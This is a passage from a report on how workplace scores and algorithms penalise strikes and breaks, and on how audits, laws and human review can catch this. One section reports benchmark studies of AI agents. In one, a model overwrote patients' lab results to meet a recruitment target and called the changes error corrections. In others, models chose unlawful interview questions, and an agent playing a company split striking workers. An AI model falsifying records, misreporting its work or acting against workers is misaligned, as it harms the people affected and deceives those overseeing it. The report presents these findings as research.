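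### What DoorDash's dispatch system rewards

A 2026 study from DoorDash, an American delivery company, describes a learned system in unusual detail (Wu, Hou and Xie, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*). The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices to earn more of a numerical reward. DoorDash already had an optimiser that matched orders with couriers. The new system changes only how much weight the optimiser gives to fast delivery compared with batching, in which one courier carries several orders.

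About every 20 seconds, the system takes three figures for each store: the number of outstanding deliveries, the typical time couriers wait there, and a measure of how scarce couriers are. It then multiplies the usual weight on speed by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. Lower values make batching more attractive. The reward is

−average of (α × delivery time + β × excess courier time)

over all deliveries in the region. Delivery time runs from the customer's order to the drop-off. Excess courier time runs from the courier's acceptance to the drop-off, minus the time a direct trip would take.

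Suppose a customer orders at 18:00, a courier accepts at 18:05 and the food arrives at 18:35. The delivery time is 35 minutes. The courier took 30 minutes and the direct trip takes 12, so the excess courier time is 18 minutes. If the courier spent five of those 18 minutes on a toilet visit, that added five minutes to both figures, just as a five-minute delay at the restaurant would have. If a courier refuses the order, the wait for another courier adds to the delivery time but not to the excess time, which starts only when a courier accepts.

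The reward therefore has no separate term for breaks or refusals, but the time they take lowers it. It also assigns no positive value to a rested courier. But the system has few ways to act on this. It does not identify individual couriers, so it cannot learn to send fewer orders to one who takes breaks. It might learn to batch orders more or less at stores where couriers often pause, which would affect everyone who collects there.

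Several safeguards limit the system further. The optimiser still makes the assignments and enforces its existing constraints, and the weight can move by at most 20% in either direction. Wu and colleagues trained the system on past records and added a penalty to discourage it from overrating choices with little support in those records. They collected the training data in only 0.5% of regions at a time, and monitored cancellations and service quality during the final experiment. These measures mainly protect customers and the reliability of dispatch, though Wu and colleagues also recommend monitoring couriers' waiting times and workload.

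A two-week experiment randomly switched about 4,000 regions between the old and new systems every two hours. The share of batched orders rose by about half a percentage point, from 47.5%. Couriers' active time per delivery fell by 1.3 seconds out of roughly 1,163, and delivery times did not change significantly. The experiment did not measure rest or refusals. The theory of omitted attributes predicts the worst results when an optimiser controls everything, and this one controls a single weight within narrow limits. This case is therefore good evidence that a production system can leave rest out of its objective, but it provides no evidence that the system reduced rest.

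### AI agents with a target to meet

An employer could also give a performance target to an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Unlike a score, such an agent can read a rule that protects workers and could take into account why a worker's output fell. But it might not follow the rule if doing so meant missing the target.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break rules to meet targets in 40 simulated workplaces, about half of them in health care. Each agent received a role, a set of ethical or legal limits, a task and a numerical target. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. One model overwrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results and described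 the changes as corrections of data errors.

The current version of the benchmark covers 12 models, several of them from 2026. Four AI models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 had violations in 62.8% of its runs. Nine of the 12 models had violations in at least 25% of their runs.

Each scenario had one version in which the prompt commanded the agent to meet the target and another in which the prompt only described the target as desirable or important.

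| Model | Violations when commanded | Violations when only given an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |

Across all the models, agents broke the limits in both the command and incentive versions of a scenario 109 times, in only the command version 50 times, and in only the incentive version 30 times. A command made violations somewhat more likely, but most models broke the limits without one. This matters for performance targets because an employer could truthfully say that it never told the software to break a rule.

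When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own violations, each model recognised between 61% and 96% of them as unethical. Missing information therefore does not explain most of these failures, and telling an agent about a worker's rights might not be enough to protect the worker.

Newer models were not reliably better. Li, Fung and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found fewer violations in five families and more in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The violation rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

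The scenarios are artificial, and no person checked the AI judges' scores, so the rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. Two scenarios are fairly close to employment. One involved a hiring assistant and had violations in 41.7% of runs. The other involved a transport fleet that had to balance safety and efficiency, and had violations in 29.2%. Neither result measures whether an agent penalised someone for a break or a strike.

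### How company policy changes an AI's choices

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, November 2026) comes closer to labour law. It asked 18 language models to prepare for job interviews by selecting 25 questions from a bank of 200. Nine licensed lawyers checked the bank. Fifty of its questions were unlawful under American federal discrimination law, so a random selection would be 25% unlawful on average.

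Some of the unlawful questions cover matters that attendance and injury scores also record: how many days an applicant was sick last year, and whether they have ever been injured at work or claimed workers' compensation. An employer that asked these questions could screen out people who had used their rights in an earlier job.

When the prompt contained only the job and its conditions, at most 6.6% of the questions any model selected were unlawful. The researchers then added one of four memos. In two, a hiring manager or a senior executive asked for more personal information. The other two cited a company policy or an insurer's requirements and had the largest effects, raising the unlawful share above 40% for the worst models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from zero to 63.4% under the policy memo, well above the rate for random selection.

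Human resources professionals did the same task, and their rate rose from 1.2% with only the job's duties to 11.6% under the policy memo. Nine of the 18 models did worse than that. Only 41 people were in the first condition and 36 in the second, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Newer models often had much lower rates than older ones. Under the insurer's memo, the rate was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini, 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's and Mistral's models generally followed the same pattern. In contrast, results were mixed in the agent benchmark, where models had an incentive to falsify data during a long task. A model that avoids an unlawful question may still break a rule when it has a target to meet and can change the records.

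Naming the relevant laws in the prompt also reduced violations, though it did not eliminate them. The typical model's violation rate fell by 10.6 percentage points under the policy memo and by 7.5 points under the insurer's memo. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all four memos fell from 36.9% to 1.2%. With the same instruction, the professionals' rate under the policy memo fell from 11.6% to 1.9%. Adding the full text of the laws made little further difference, which suggests that the models had already learned enough law but needed a prompt to apply it.

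The models in *HireWatch* followed a written memo during the test rather than learning to discriminate from a reward, so the results mainly show how an employer's policy can push software towards unlawful choices. Several of the unlawful questions that the models chose most often sounded practical, such as those about childcare or religious holidays. A company policy could similarly describe strike records as information about "reliability", but Nghiem and colleagues did not test this.

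### A simulated company that divided its workers

One AI experiment does include strikes. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to play a company and three workers over four simulated months. The company aimed to maximise its profit and capital. The workers wanted more money, shorter hours and a safer workplace, and could negotiate, sue, protest or strike.

In the version with no laws, the company agent tried to divide the workers eight times over six runs, for example by offering some of them better overtime pay. After seven of those attempts, fewer than two workers kept protesting. No one had told the agent to break strikes, so this is some evidence that an AI system can arrive at such a tactic from a profit goal. But the language model may have been reproducing stories of labour conflict from its training data. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear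 how many protests would have ended anyway.

In another version, which resembles an attendance score, the researchers charged workers a fee for filing a lawsuit and counted the filing as an absence. Workers' average welfare was 69.6, compared with 74.7 when suing carried neither penalty. They also chose ordinary work more often, an average of 19 times compared with 14.2, which is consistent with a chilling effect. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fee from that of the absence, and the researchers, not the company, wrote the absence rule.

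### An experiment that would settle the question

As of early December 2026, no published experiment or study of a deployed system appears to show a learned system starting to suppress strikes or breaks without being instructed to. In the union campaigns that Reiber and colleagues studied, employers deliberately used technology against organising. Platforms may have run relevant tests internally, since they have the data.

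Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of learning from the effect of lost time. Researchers could build a simulated depot with 1,000 workers and let a learned system offer them shifts, with completed deliveries as its only reward. Two hundred workers would miss two shifts each because of a strike. Another 200, equally productive, would miss the same number because of vehicle breakdowns, and the remaining 600 would miss none.

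If the system later offered strikers and workers with breakdowns equally few shifts, it would be penalising lost time whatever the reason. If it offered strikers fewer, it would have learned something specific about strikes, perhaps because strikers tend to be absent together and are harder to replace. Comparing the system with a version that uses a fixed attendance rule would show how much of the penalty came from learning. The researchers could also add new workers to the depot's most strike-prone shift and check whether they got fewer offers even though they had never gone on strike.

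A similar test for breaks could use a platform's real records. The platform would retrain one copy of its deadline model on all trips, and another only on trips in which riders obeyed traffic lights and had time to rest. If the gap between their deadlines grew over several rounds of retraining, it would show how much the first copy had learned from skipped breaks and traffic violations. Both copies could run in the background, so no rider would have to work to the harsher deadlines.

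Researchers could adapt the existing benchmark so that an AI agent acts as a shift manager with an output target and a written ban on retaliation. The agent would receive records of two workers with equal output and equal lost time, one of whom had organised a petition. Researchers would then compare how often the agent warned each worker when the prompt ordered it to meet the target and when the prompt only offered an incentive.

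## How the known cases came to light and how audits can find others

The known cases came to light when workers noticed a deduction, a union objected to a booking rule, or journalists published a company's documents, not through routine tests of a score. A court or an authority then looked into them. This process can take years. Amazon introduced its nationwide unpaid-time (UPT) policy in December 2021 and agreed to restore strikers' hours more than four years later.

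| Case | How it came to light | First step | Finding | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scanner data in France | Data protection inspection | November 2019 | Fine, December 2023 | Court reduced the fine, December 2025 |
| Deliveroo's booking priority in Italy | Union lawsuit | December 2019 | Ruling, December 2020 | Deliveroo ended the system, November 2020 |
| Amazon's time-off-task records at JFK8 | Documents Amazon filed with the labour board | February 2020 | No known ruling | Vice published details, 2022 |
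| Glovo's courier app in Italy | Outside analysis of the app and data protection inspections | 2021 | Fine, November 2024 | Inspections, December 2022 to July 2023 |
| Amazon's UPT deductions | Labour board charge | June 2022 | Ruling, February 2025 | Policy, December 2021; settlement, March 2026 |
| Amazon's research on injuries | Senate inquiry | June 2023 | Staff report, December 2024 | Amazon's own study, 2020 |
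| Amazon managers' notes on strikers in Italy | Press reports, then an inspection | February 2026 | Order, February 2026 | Notes date back to 2022 |

### Lawsuits and labour board charges

A union that sues can make a company defend its rules in court. In Bologna, Deliveroo had the burden of explaining the formula. Because the unions were challenging the rule itself, they did not need any rider's records, but the case also could not show how many riders had lost shifts.

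A lawsuit that depends on individual records can fail if the company no longer has them. Four Glovo riders are suing Foodinho in Milan for recognition as employees or something close to it, and for unpaid wages since 2019. The judge asked for documents on their shifts and the incentive system. LaPresse (2026) reports that Foodinho's general manager told the court in January that the company had been deleting historical shift data since May 2025 on the instructions of its privacy officer. European law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so Foodinho may have had a legitimate reason, but nobody can now use the deleted records to check how the system treated the riders.

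The National Labor Relations Board cannot open a case until someone files a charge, generally within six months of the event. The Board's staff then investigate and can subpoena records. Amazonians United filed the first UPT charge 13 days after the walkout in Bellmawr, but the hearing took place almost two years later. Combining nine cases revealed the same automatic deduction at warehouses from Maryland to California. UPT covers only workers on regular schedules, but the combined cases also revealed that Amazon had penalised strikers in Missouri who were "flex" employees by giving them attendance points.

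The number of workers affected is still unknown. Amchan, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC and Amazonians United South Jersey*, named four strikers who lost hours, although 50 to 70 people had joined a single walkout in San Bernardino, California. The recommended order would have made Amazon hand over timecards and electronic records so that the Board could calculate how many hours the company owed. When the Teamsters announced the settlement, they did not say how many workers would get hours back.

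Labour board cases also depend on the Board's General Counsel, who decides which charges to pursue and can settle a case without the union's agreement. Such a settlement can end the case before a judge has established what happened. In a September 2026 letter, House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats objected to two settlements of this kind that the General Counsel had offered Amazon. Both concerned Amazon's responsibility for delivery drivers who work for its contractors, and neither involved UPT.

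### Inspections

Inspectors can examine records that workers have never seen. In February 2026, after press reports, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, spent four days at Amazon's warehouse in Passo Corese, near Rome, where about 1,800 people work. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) describes a platform, linked to the attendance system, that prompts managers to interview workers after an absence. One of the triggers is a high Bradford Factor, an absence score that employers usually calculate as

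(number of separate absences)² × total days absent.

A single ten-day illness scores 10, while ten separate one-day absences score 1,000. If the employer counts strikes as absences, a worker who joins ten one-day strikes scores a hundred times as high as a colleague who is ill for ten days in a row. The Garante did not establish whether Amazon's version counted strikes, but managers did discuss strikes in the interviews.

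The inspectors obtained managers' notes on every worker at the site since January 2022. One manager described a worker as "definitely involved in a trade union" and wrote that their behaviour needed monitoring. Another worker had apologised for striking. In a third case, the manager wrote that "the strike-related events ceased" after their last conversation.

These notes are unusually direct evidence that absence interviews may have discouraged people from striking, but they do not prove it, because the strikes may simply have ended. Some managers also believed that workers were using strike hours as extra time off, and one worker had reportedly promised to manage sports commitments without using strike hours.

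The Garante ordered Amazon to stop using such notes and to check its other Italian sites for them. It also banned four cameras near toilets and break areas. Amazon said only that it was examining the decision closely, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026). The order did not ban the Bradford Factor, and the Garante did not say whether anyone had lost pay or a job after an interview. Data protection inspectors mainly ask whether a company may hold and use certain data, so they can overlook a penalty that the company calculates from ordinary attendance records. The process can also be slow. French inspectors visited Amazon in November 2019, according to PPC Land, and the company's appeal ended more than six years later.

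Labour inspectors are better placed to examine the penalty itself. Digital Policy Alert reports that Italy's labour inspectorate and financial police took part in the Amazon investigation, which also covered a second warehouse, but the February order contains only data protection findings. In the United States, safety inspectors found injuries missing from Amazon's logs, but their remit is hazards and record-keeping, and the fines are small. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that the proposed fines for more than 50 violations over two years totalled less than $300,000.

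Outsiders sometimes find leads for inspectors. In 2021 the research group Tracking Exposed reverse-engineered Glovo's courier app, meaning that it studied how the app worked without having the source code. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* says the researchers found a "hidden rating score" that did not match the "excellence" score visible to couriers. They could not establish how Glovo calculated the hidden score or whether it affected anyone's work.

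Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* links this research to a complaint and then to a €5 million fine in November 2024. The research was not the only cause. According to Garante Privacy (2024), the authority had already begun inspecting Foodinho on its own initiative in December 2022, and it returned in July 2023 after receiving a report about the app. The authority's decision also required Foodinho to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings (Eurofound, 2024).

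### Parliamentary inquiries and company documents

A legislative inquiry can cover a whole company and isn't limited to one statute. The Senate HELP Committee heard from nearly 500 workers and obtained parts of Amazon's internal research. But when it asked about quotas and discipline, Amazon supplied very little. Beyond that, the company provided only a briefing from an ergonomics manager and tours of two sites. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but the staff describe only requests. The staff therefore never had a complete set of warnings, so they couldn't count how many followed a toilet visit or an injury.

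Documents can also become public by accident, as the JFK8 guidelines did after Amazon filed them with the labour board. Amazon chose the sample records it filed with them, so nobody can use those records to estimate how often managers excused a toilet visit. Leaked documents have a similar weakness because the person who leaks them chooses what to copy.

Even published cases can be hard to find. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 386* collects three press reports about time off task. The entry describes a failure to account for breaks and equipment faults, which can affect any worker, but its automated classification labels the harm "unequal performance across groups". Somebody looking for penalties for breaks would probably not search under that label.

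### Drivers who pooled their data

In Britain and the European Union, people have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used this right to audit Uber from the outside. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the data on behalf of 258 British drivers. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. Fifteen drivers then helped the researchers decide what to measure.

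They wanted to know what changed after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023. Under this system, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Among the 114 drivers with data for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07.

Uber had said that its share of fares was stable at 25%. That was true of the average, but the median had risen to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Drivers' hourly earnings, like Dana's rate, also depended on which hours were counted. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers earned £29.46 an hour counting only the time they spent collecting and carrying passengers, and £15.98 with waiting time included.

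Of the drivers' questions, those about refused trips come closest to protected conduct. Some drivers suspected that turning down a job brought them fewer offers. Drivers whose pay had held up accepted slightly more trips, but accepting more trips could raise hourly pay even if Uber never penalised a refusal. Uber denies penalising refusals. Responding to a different survey of drivers, a spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that drivers were free to decline trips and that the survey's sample was unrepresentative.

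Binns and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and people who have had trouble with Uber may be more likely to sign up. The researchers could not separate the effect of the new pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. The files also lacked passenger fares for a year, and because Uber supplied no trip numbers, the researchers had to match payments to trips by their timestamps. Still, the sample was much larger than that of FairFare, an American project that gathered 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, according to Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*.

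Researchers could use the same kind of data to test for penalties after a strike. They would need enough strikers and non-strikers to take part, and the strikers would have to identify themselves, because an app log may record a driver on strike only as offline.

Some companies no longer have the relevant data. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria request their records from two outsourcing companies, Sama and Teleperformance. They argued that European law applied because the companies transfer workers' data to or from Europe. Between November 2024 and March 2025, four of the five obtained a contract or letter of appointment. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify.

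Teleperformance told one worker it kept employment data for five years. It told another it had deleted performance reviews and records of attendance and leave, as it does once a former worker's account has been inactive for 12 or 20 months. Without such records, nobody can check whether sick leave lowered a worker's score. Fear of retaliation helped keep the sample small. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research found similar fears among platform workers in the EU, many of whom did not know they could ask for their data.

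### Recalculating the score

An auditor with access to an employer's records can measure the harm directly. The simplest method is to calculate every score with and without protected time and count the workers whose status changes. Amazon's attendance system can already recalculate an individual worker's balance when human resources staff recode an absence. Recoding would have changed the balance of Lauren Barry, the Bellmawr striker, from minus 5 hours to plus 2.

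In a hypothetical company with 1,000 workers, 80 strike for one shift. The auditor then counts how many workers score below the dismissal threshold.

| Group | Workers | Below the threshold | Below it with strike hours restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikers | 80 | 12 (15%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| Everyone else | 920 | 28 (3%) | 28 (3%) |
| All workers | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 30 (3%) |

The gap between 15% and 3% is suspicious, but strikers might already have had worse attendance. The auditor can check this by recalculating the scores with only the strike hours changed. Two of the 12 strikers below the threshold would have been there anyway, so the strike accounts for the other ten. The remaining 68 strikers also lost hours, so the auditor should report how far each balance fell.

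If the employer uses a percentile threshold, the auditor has to remove protected time for everybody and recalculate the cut-off. Short breaks are harder to handle because the log may not contain the reason for a gap. The auditor can then calculate a range, first treating every unexplained gap of up to, say, 15 minutes as protected and then treating none as protected.

### Comparing workers before and after a strike

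Recalculating a score cannot reveal a manager who gives strikers worse shifts or starts looking for other reasons to discipline them. To find such effects, the auditor can compare how results changed for strikers and for similar workers who did not strike:

effect = (strikers after − strikers before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose 2.5% of both groups were below the threshold before the strike. The share then rose by 12.5 percentage points among strikers and about half a point among everyone else. The difference is 12 points, or between nine and ten of the 80 strikers, which agrees with the recalculation. If the comparison had shown a much larger effect than the recalculation, the auditor would have reason to look at what managers did after the strike.

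The two groups must be similar in other ways. The Bellmawr strikers were moving to new sites, so a fall in their rates that summer could have come from a longer commute or unfamiliar work. An audit should compare them with colleagues who also moved but had not walked out. Small strikes are also hard to assess. If only ten people strike, one worker whose rate falls because of a sick child can raise the share of strikers below the threshold by ten percentage points.

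Penalties on platforms can also be hard to detect, because a worker may lose visibility gradually rather than through a single decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, gives many platform workers a right to explanations and reviews of automated decisions. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, warns that workers may be unable to distinguish action by the platform from falling demand or a change in their profile. Wang recommends keeping records that link each change in ranking to its date, the type of job and the work available at the time.

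### Sending matched records through the system

Auditors can also test a system with invented workers whose records differ in only one fact. A basic test needs three workers: one who worked every shift, one who missed a shift to strike, and one who missed a shift for jury duty, which the employer excuses. If the striker scores lower than the juror, the system treats a protected absence worse than an excused one. The same comparison led Amchan to find discrimination at Amazon.

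An auditor who makes the wrong comparison can miss the harm. A score that doesn't take into account why someone was absent will give the same result to a striker and a worker who overslept. An auditor who checks only whether equal absences get equal scores would approve it, even though the law protects the striker's absence.

This method is particularly useful for learned systems, because the auditor does not have to understand the formula. The test records should also vary by shift, site and team, because a model can use these as stand-ins for strikes. But an outside auditor needs the company's permission to test a copy of the system. The test also leaves out managers' decisions, unless managers review some of the invented records without knowing they are invented.

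### Why common checks miss the harm

A company might check its attendance system for accuracy and find no errors, because the strikers really did miss their shift. Even if the auditor counted the ten strikers as mistakes, the system would have classified 99% of the 1,000 workers correctly. Yet a quarter of the 40 workers below the threshold are there only because they went on strike.

Tests for race or sex bias can also miss a penalty on strikers. Suppose that half the workforce, half the strikers and half of the 40 workers below the threshold are women. Men and women then fall below the threshold at the same rate, 4%, and the system passes. The same can happen with race. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring and promotion tools requires comparisons by sex and by race or ethnicity. An auditor who copied that approach would never compare strikers with non-strikers. However, that comparison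 requires a record of who went on strike, and keeping such a record is itself a danger.

Counting penalties misses people who were too afraid to act. In the UPT cases, Amazon had disciplined nobody over strike hours, so the count would have been zero. Suppose that 200 people at the invented company wanted to strike, but 120 stayed at work for fear of losing hours. Recalculating the scores would still identify only ten penalties, because the 120 have no strike hours to restore. If all 200 had been too afraid to strike, the auditor would find no penalties.

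To find these people, an auditor has to look for strikes, complaints and breaks that didn't happen. One way is to compare how often workers do these things before and after the employer introduces a score, or at similar sites with and without one. Another is to compare workers with low and high balances. If a strike deducts seven hours, workers with five hours left risk a negative balance, while colleagues with 40 do not. If the first group strikes much less often, fear of the score is one possible reason. Those workers may also be less able to afford a day without pay, so the auditor would need to check whether the same gap existed before the policy. The auditor could also use an anonymous survey to ask people why they stayed at work, but a union or an independent researcher should run it, because workers who fear a penalty are unlikely to tell their employer.

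## Whether exceptions, human review or limits on the measure work

If an audit finds that a score pushed ten strikers below the dismissal threshold, the employer could excuse the strike hours, ask a manager to review each case, or change the measure so that lost time counts for less. Some laws require one or more of these remedies. There is more evidence on whether companies comply with such laws than on whether workers then use their rights more freely.

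### Excusing strikers without listing them

An employer that restores hours to strikers but not to workers who overslept normally has to record who was on strike. Managers can then see who took part, and the record stays in the database after the dispute ends. Managers at Amazon's warehouse near Rome kept notes on workers' strikes and union involvement, so workers have reason to fear misuse of such records.

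The employer often already has some of the information an exemption requires. Supervisors may see who walks out, and an employer that withholds pay for the missing hours knows who did not work. But an exemption usually requires the reason for the missing hours, while payroll requires only their number. An employer can limit what it learns in several ways.

| Method | What the employer has to know | Main weakness |
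|---|---|---|
| Strike code for each worker | Who went on strike, and when | Creates a list that managers can search |
| General code for all excused absences | Who had an excused absence | Can reveal strikers if managers see the dates |
| Dropping the day from everyone's score | That a strike took place | Also excuses unrelated absences |
| Allowance of hours for any absence | Nothing about the reason | Strikers use up hours that others keep |
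| Outside body that holds the balances | Which workers fall below the threshold | Needs a body that both sides trust |
| No penalty for absence | Nothing about the reason | Removes an incentive to attend |

A general code for excused absences protects strikers less than it seems to if managers can see who was absent on the day of a strike. Suppose that 20 workers at a company have excused absences for other reasons each working day. If another 80 strike for a day, 100 people have the code that day, and a manager who picks one of them at random has an 80% chance of picking a striker. Strikers are harder to identify if managers see only monthly totals. Over 20 working days, the other excused absences add up to 400, so an excused absence picked at random from that month has only a 17% chance of being due to the strike.

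An employer can avoid recording who went on strike by leaving the whole strike day out of every worker's score. The union would tell the employer that a strike had taken place, without naming anyone. At Deliveroo, the strike day would have been removed from the fourteen days used for each rider's statistics. This approach would also fit the Palermo court's view that couriers need not declare a strike individually.

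The employer gives up little if strikes are large and rare. If 2% of the other 920 workers at the hypothetical company were absent without an excuse on the strike day, about 18 people would escape a deduction. The method is harder to defend when two people walk out and the employer has to ignore a day's attendance for a thousand. Workers without a union may also have nobody to announce the strike for them.

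Amazon already gives workers a bank of unpaid time for any absence, but strikes use up the same hours as illness or a late bus. A worker with ten hours can strike for seven without giving a reason, which leaves only three for other absences. Refilling the bank after a strike, as the labour board judge recommended, requires Amazon to find out who took part.

An exemption can also excuse an absence but leave another penalty in place. Dyer's employer gave no points for medical leave, but taking it restarted the count of days needed to remove old points. This suggests that employers should check whether the worker still ends up worse off, not just whether the system applied the right code. Such gaps could be mistakes, or employers could be interpreting exemptions narrowly. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether workers strike or take leave more often after an employer excuses those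 absences.

### A fixed allowance for breaks

Excusing toilet visits raises a similar problem, because a log of them could reveal a pregnancy or a bladder condition. The employer could instead subtract the same number of minutes from every worker's shift when calculating scores, and keep no record of how workers use that time.

Deducting 30 minutes would give Dana a rate of 97.7 (733 items over 7.5 hours), above the target of 95. But an equally fast worker who needed 70 minutes would pick 683 items, score 91 and still receive a warning. A fixed allowance therefore helps most workers but can fail those who need the most time.

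A flat allowance for protected time doesn't help workers who are disciplined by percentile rank. Dividing each worker's output by 7.5 hours instead of eight raises every score by the same proportion, so the same people remain in the slowest five percent. To protect them, the employer would have to record and subtract each person's actual protected time, or stop disciplining people by rank.

### What a human reviewer can see and change

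In human review, a person with the power to change an automated decision examines it. This could help where a score leaves out the reason for an absence, if the reviewer learns the reason and accepts it. At Amazon, some reviewers knew the reason and still upheld the penalty. The manager in Washington State excused the walk to the toilet but not the time spent there, and the station manager in Bellmawr refused to restore hours that he knew strikers had lost.

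Other reviewers may not understand how the score arose. In the OECD's survey of managers, the second most reported problem was being unable to follow the logic of algorithmic decisions. A manager who sees only that Dana scored 92 has no reason to ask about the safety office.

The best available figures on overturned decisions come from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that an algorithm had locked nearly a third of those surveyed out of their accounts at least once. Nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. Platforms evidently do reverse such decisions, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the remaining workers deserved the penalty. The figure also concerns accusations of wrongdoing, and a platform may be more willing to admit that a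 driver did not commit fraud than that a strike should not lower a score.

An overturn rate can also mislead because it may be high even when most wrongly penalised workers keep their penalties. Suppose a score wrongly penalises 40 workers and 20 of them ask for a review. Reviewers learn about the protected conduct in 10 of those cases and cancel the penalty in eight. The overturn rate is 80% when reviewers have the information, but only eight of the 40 workers get their penalty cancelled. A low overturn rate could mean either that the original decisions were sound or that reviewers approve whatever the software proposes.

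Review offers even less to workers who comply out of fear, because they may never receive a penalty that they could ask anyone to review. Simet and Bacciarelli describe drivers in about a dozen countries who accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their rating and put their account at risk.

Regulators can punish companies that make such decisions without human review. In August 2026, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine that large gives platforms a strong reason to add a human reviewer, but less reason to make the review thorough unless regulators also check what reviewers know and how often they change the outcome.

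### Warehouse quota laws

California's AB 701, a warehouse quota law that took effect in January 2022, instead limits what an employer may demand. The Markup's *Fighting for the Right to Pee* (2021) describes the complaints behind the law, including that of Yesenia Barrera, who said Amazon dismissed her after about 60 minutes of time off task in a ten-hour shift. Three toilet visits made up part of that time.

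The law applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. They must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the penalty for missing it. They may not enforce a quota they have not told workers about, or one that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. Toilet time includes a reasonable walk there and back.

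The word "prevents" is hard to apply because the same quota can leave time for breaks for one worker but not another. With 40 minutes of protected time in an eight-hour shift, a worker must pick almost 104 items an hour while active to meet a target of 95 an hour across the whole shift. A colleague who picks 105 an hour can take those breaks and still meet the target, but Dana, who picks 100, cannot. An employer could argue that the quota leaves enough time for a typical worker, while Dana could reply that the law protects each worker's breaks.

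AB 701 also treats time spent complying with safety law as productive time. This helps with a measure of idle minutes, because the employer can no longer count that time as off task. It may not help with a rate. If Dana's twenty minutes in the safety office count as productive but stay in the divisor, the rate remains 92. To correct it, the employer would have to take those minutes out of the divisor, which gives 95.6, or credit Dana with the items a worker would normally pick in that time. The law does not specify a formula.

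Workers who believe a quota has violated their rights can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. If the employer penalises a worker within 90 days of the worker's first such request in a year, or of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to rebut it. This reduces the worker's burden of proving the employer's motive. But the protection covers requests and complaints about quotas, and the law has no exemption for strikes.

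In June 2024, California's Labor Commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands, or $100 each. The commissioner said Amazon had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it did not need to, because it had no fixed quotas and compared workers with their peers. The commissioner rejected this, saying the law was meant to prevent exactly that kind of system. Amazon appealed, and the status of the appeal is unclear.

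If Amazon's argument succeeded, an employer could avoid the duty to disclose by replacing a fixed target with a percentile threshold and saying it had no quota. Workers would then know even less about how fast they had to work. A final ruling for the commissioner would close that loophole in California, but it would not establish that Amazon had penalised any particular worker for a break, because the fines concerned disclosure.

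New York passed a similar law in 2022, Minnesota and Washington followed in 2023, and Oregon in 2024. Some of these laws fill gaps in California's. Minnesota's definition of a quota also covers systems that sort a worker's minutes into time spent on and off tasks, as Amazon's idle-time records do. Washington's law lists activities that a quota must allow time for, such as rest breaks, toilet visits and getting safety equipment.

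No published study appears to have measured whether these laws led workers to take more breaks or suffer fewer injuries. Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare warehouses in states that had just adopted one with similar warehouses in states that had not. They would need records of breaks as well as injuries, because a law that made workers more willing to report injuries could make warehouses look more dangerous.

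Retailers opposed AB 701, saying it threatened their ability to set standards. The California Retailers Association warned in The Markup that "potentially open-ended" toilet access would make enforcing production standards more complex. The law professor Veena Dubal replied in the same article that the bill was mild because it essentially told warehouses to follow existing health and safety law.

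How much output an employer loses by excusing breaks depends on how workers respond. If they already take the breaks, excusing them cancels some warnings but loses no output. If each worker takes ten more minutes in a nine-hour shift, output falls by at most 1.9%, and by less if rested workers pick faster. Retailers have a stronger argument about abuse, because a worker could claim that any gap was a toilet visit. An employer could investigate unusually long gaps without deducting points for every gap, but it would then rely on managers' judgement, which workers often distrust.

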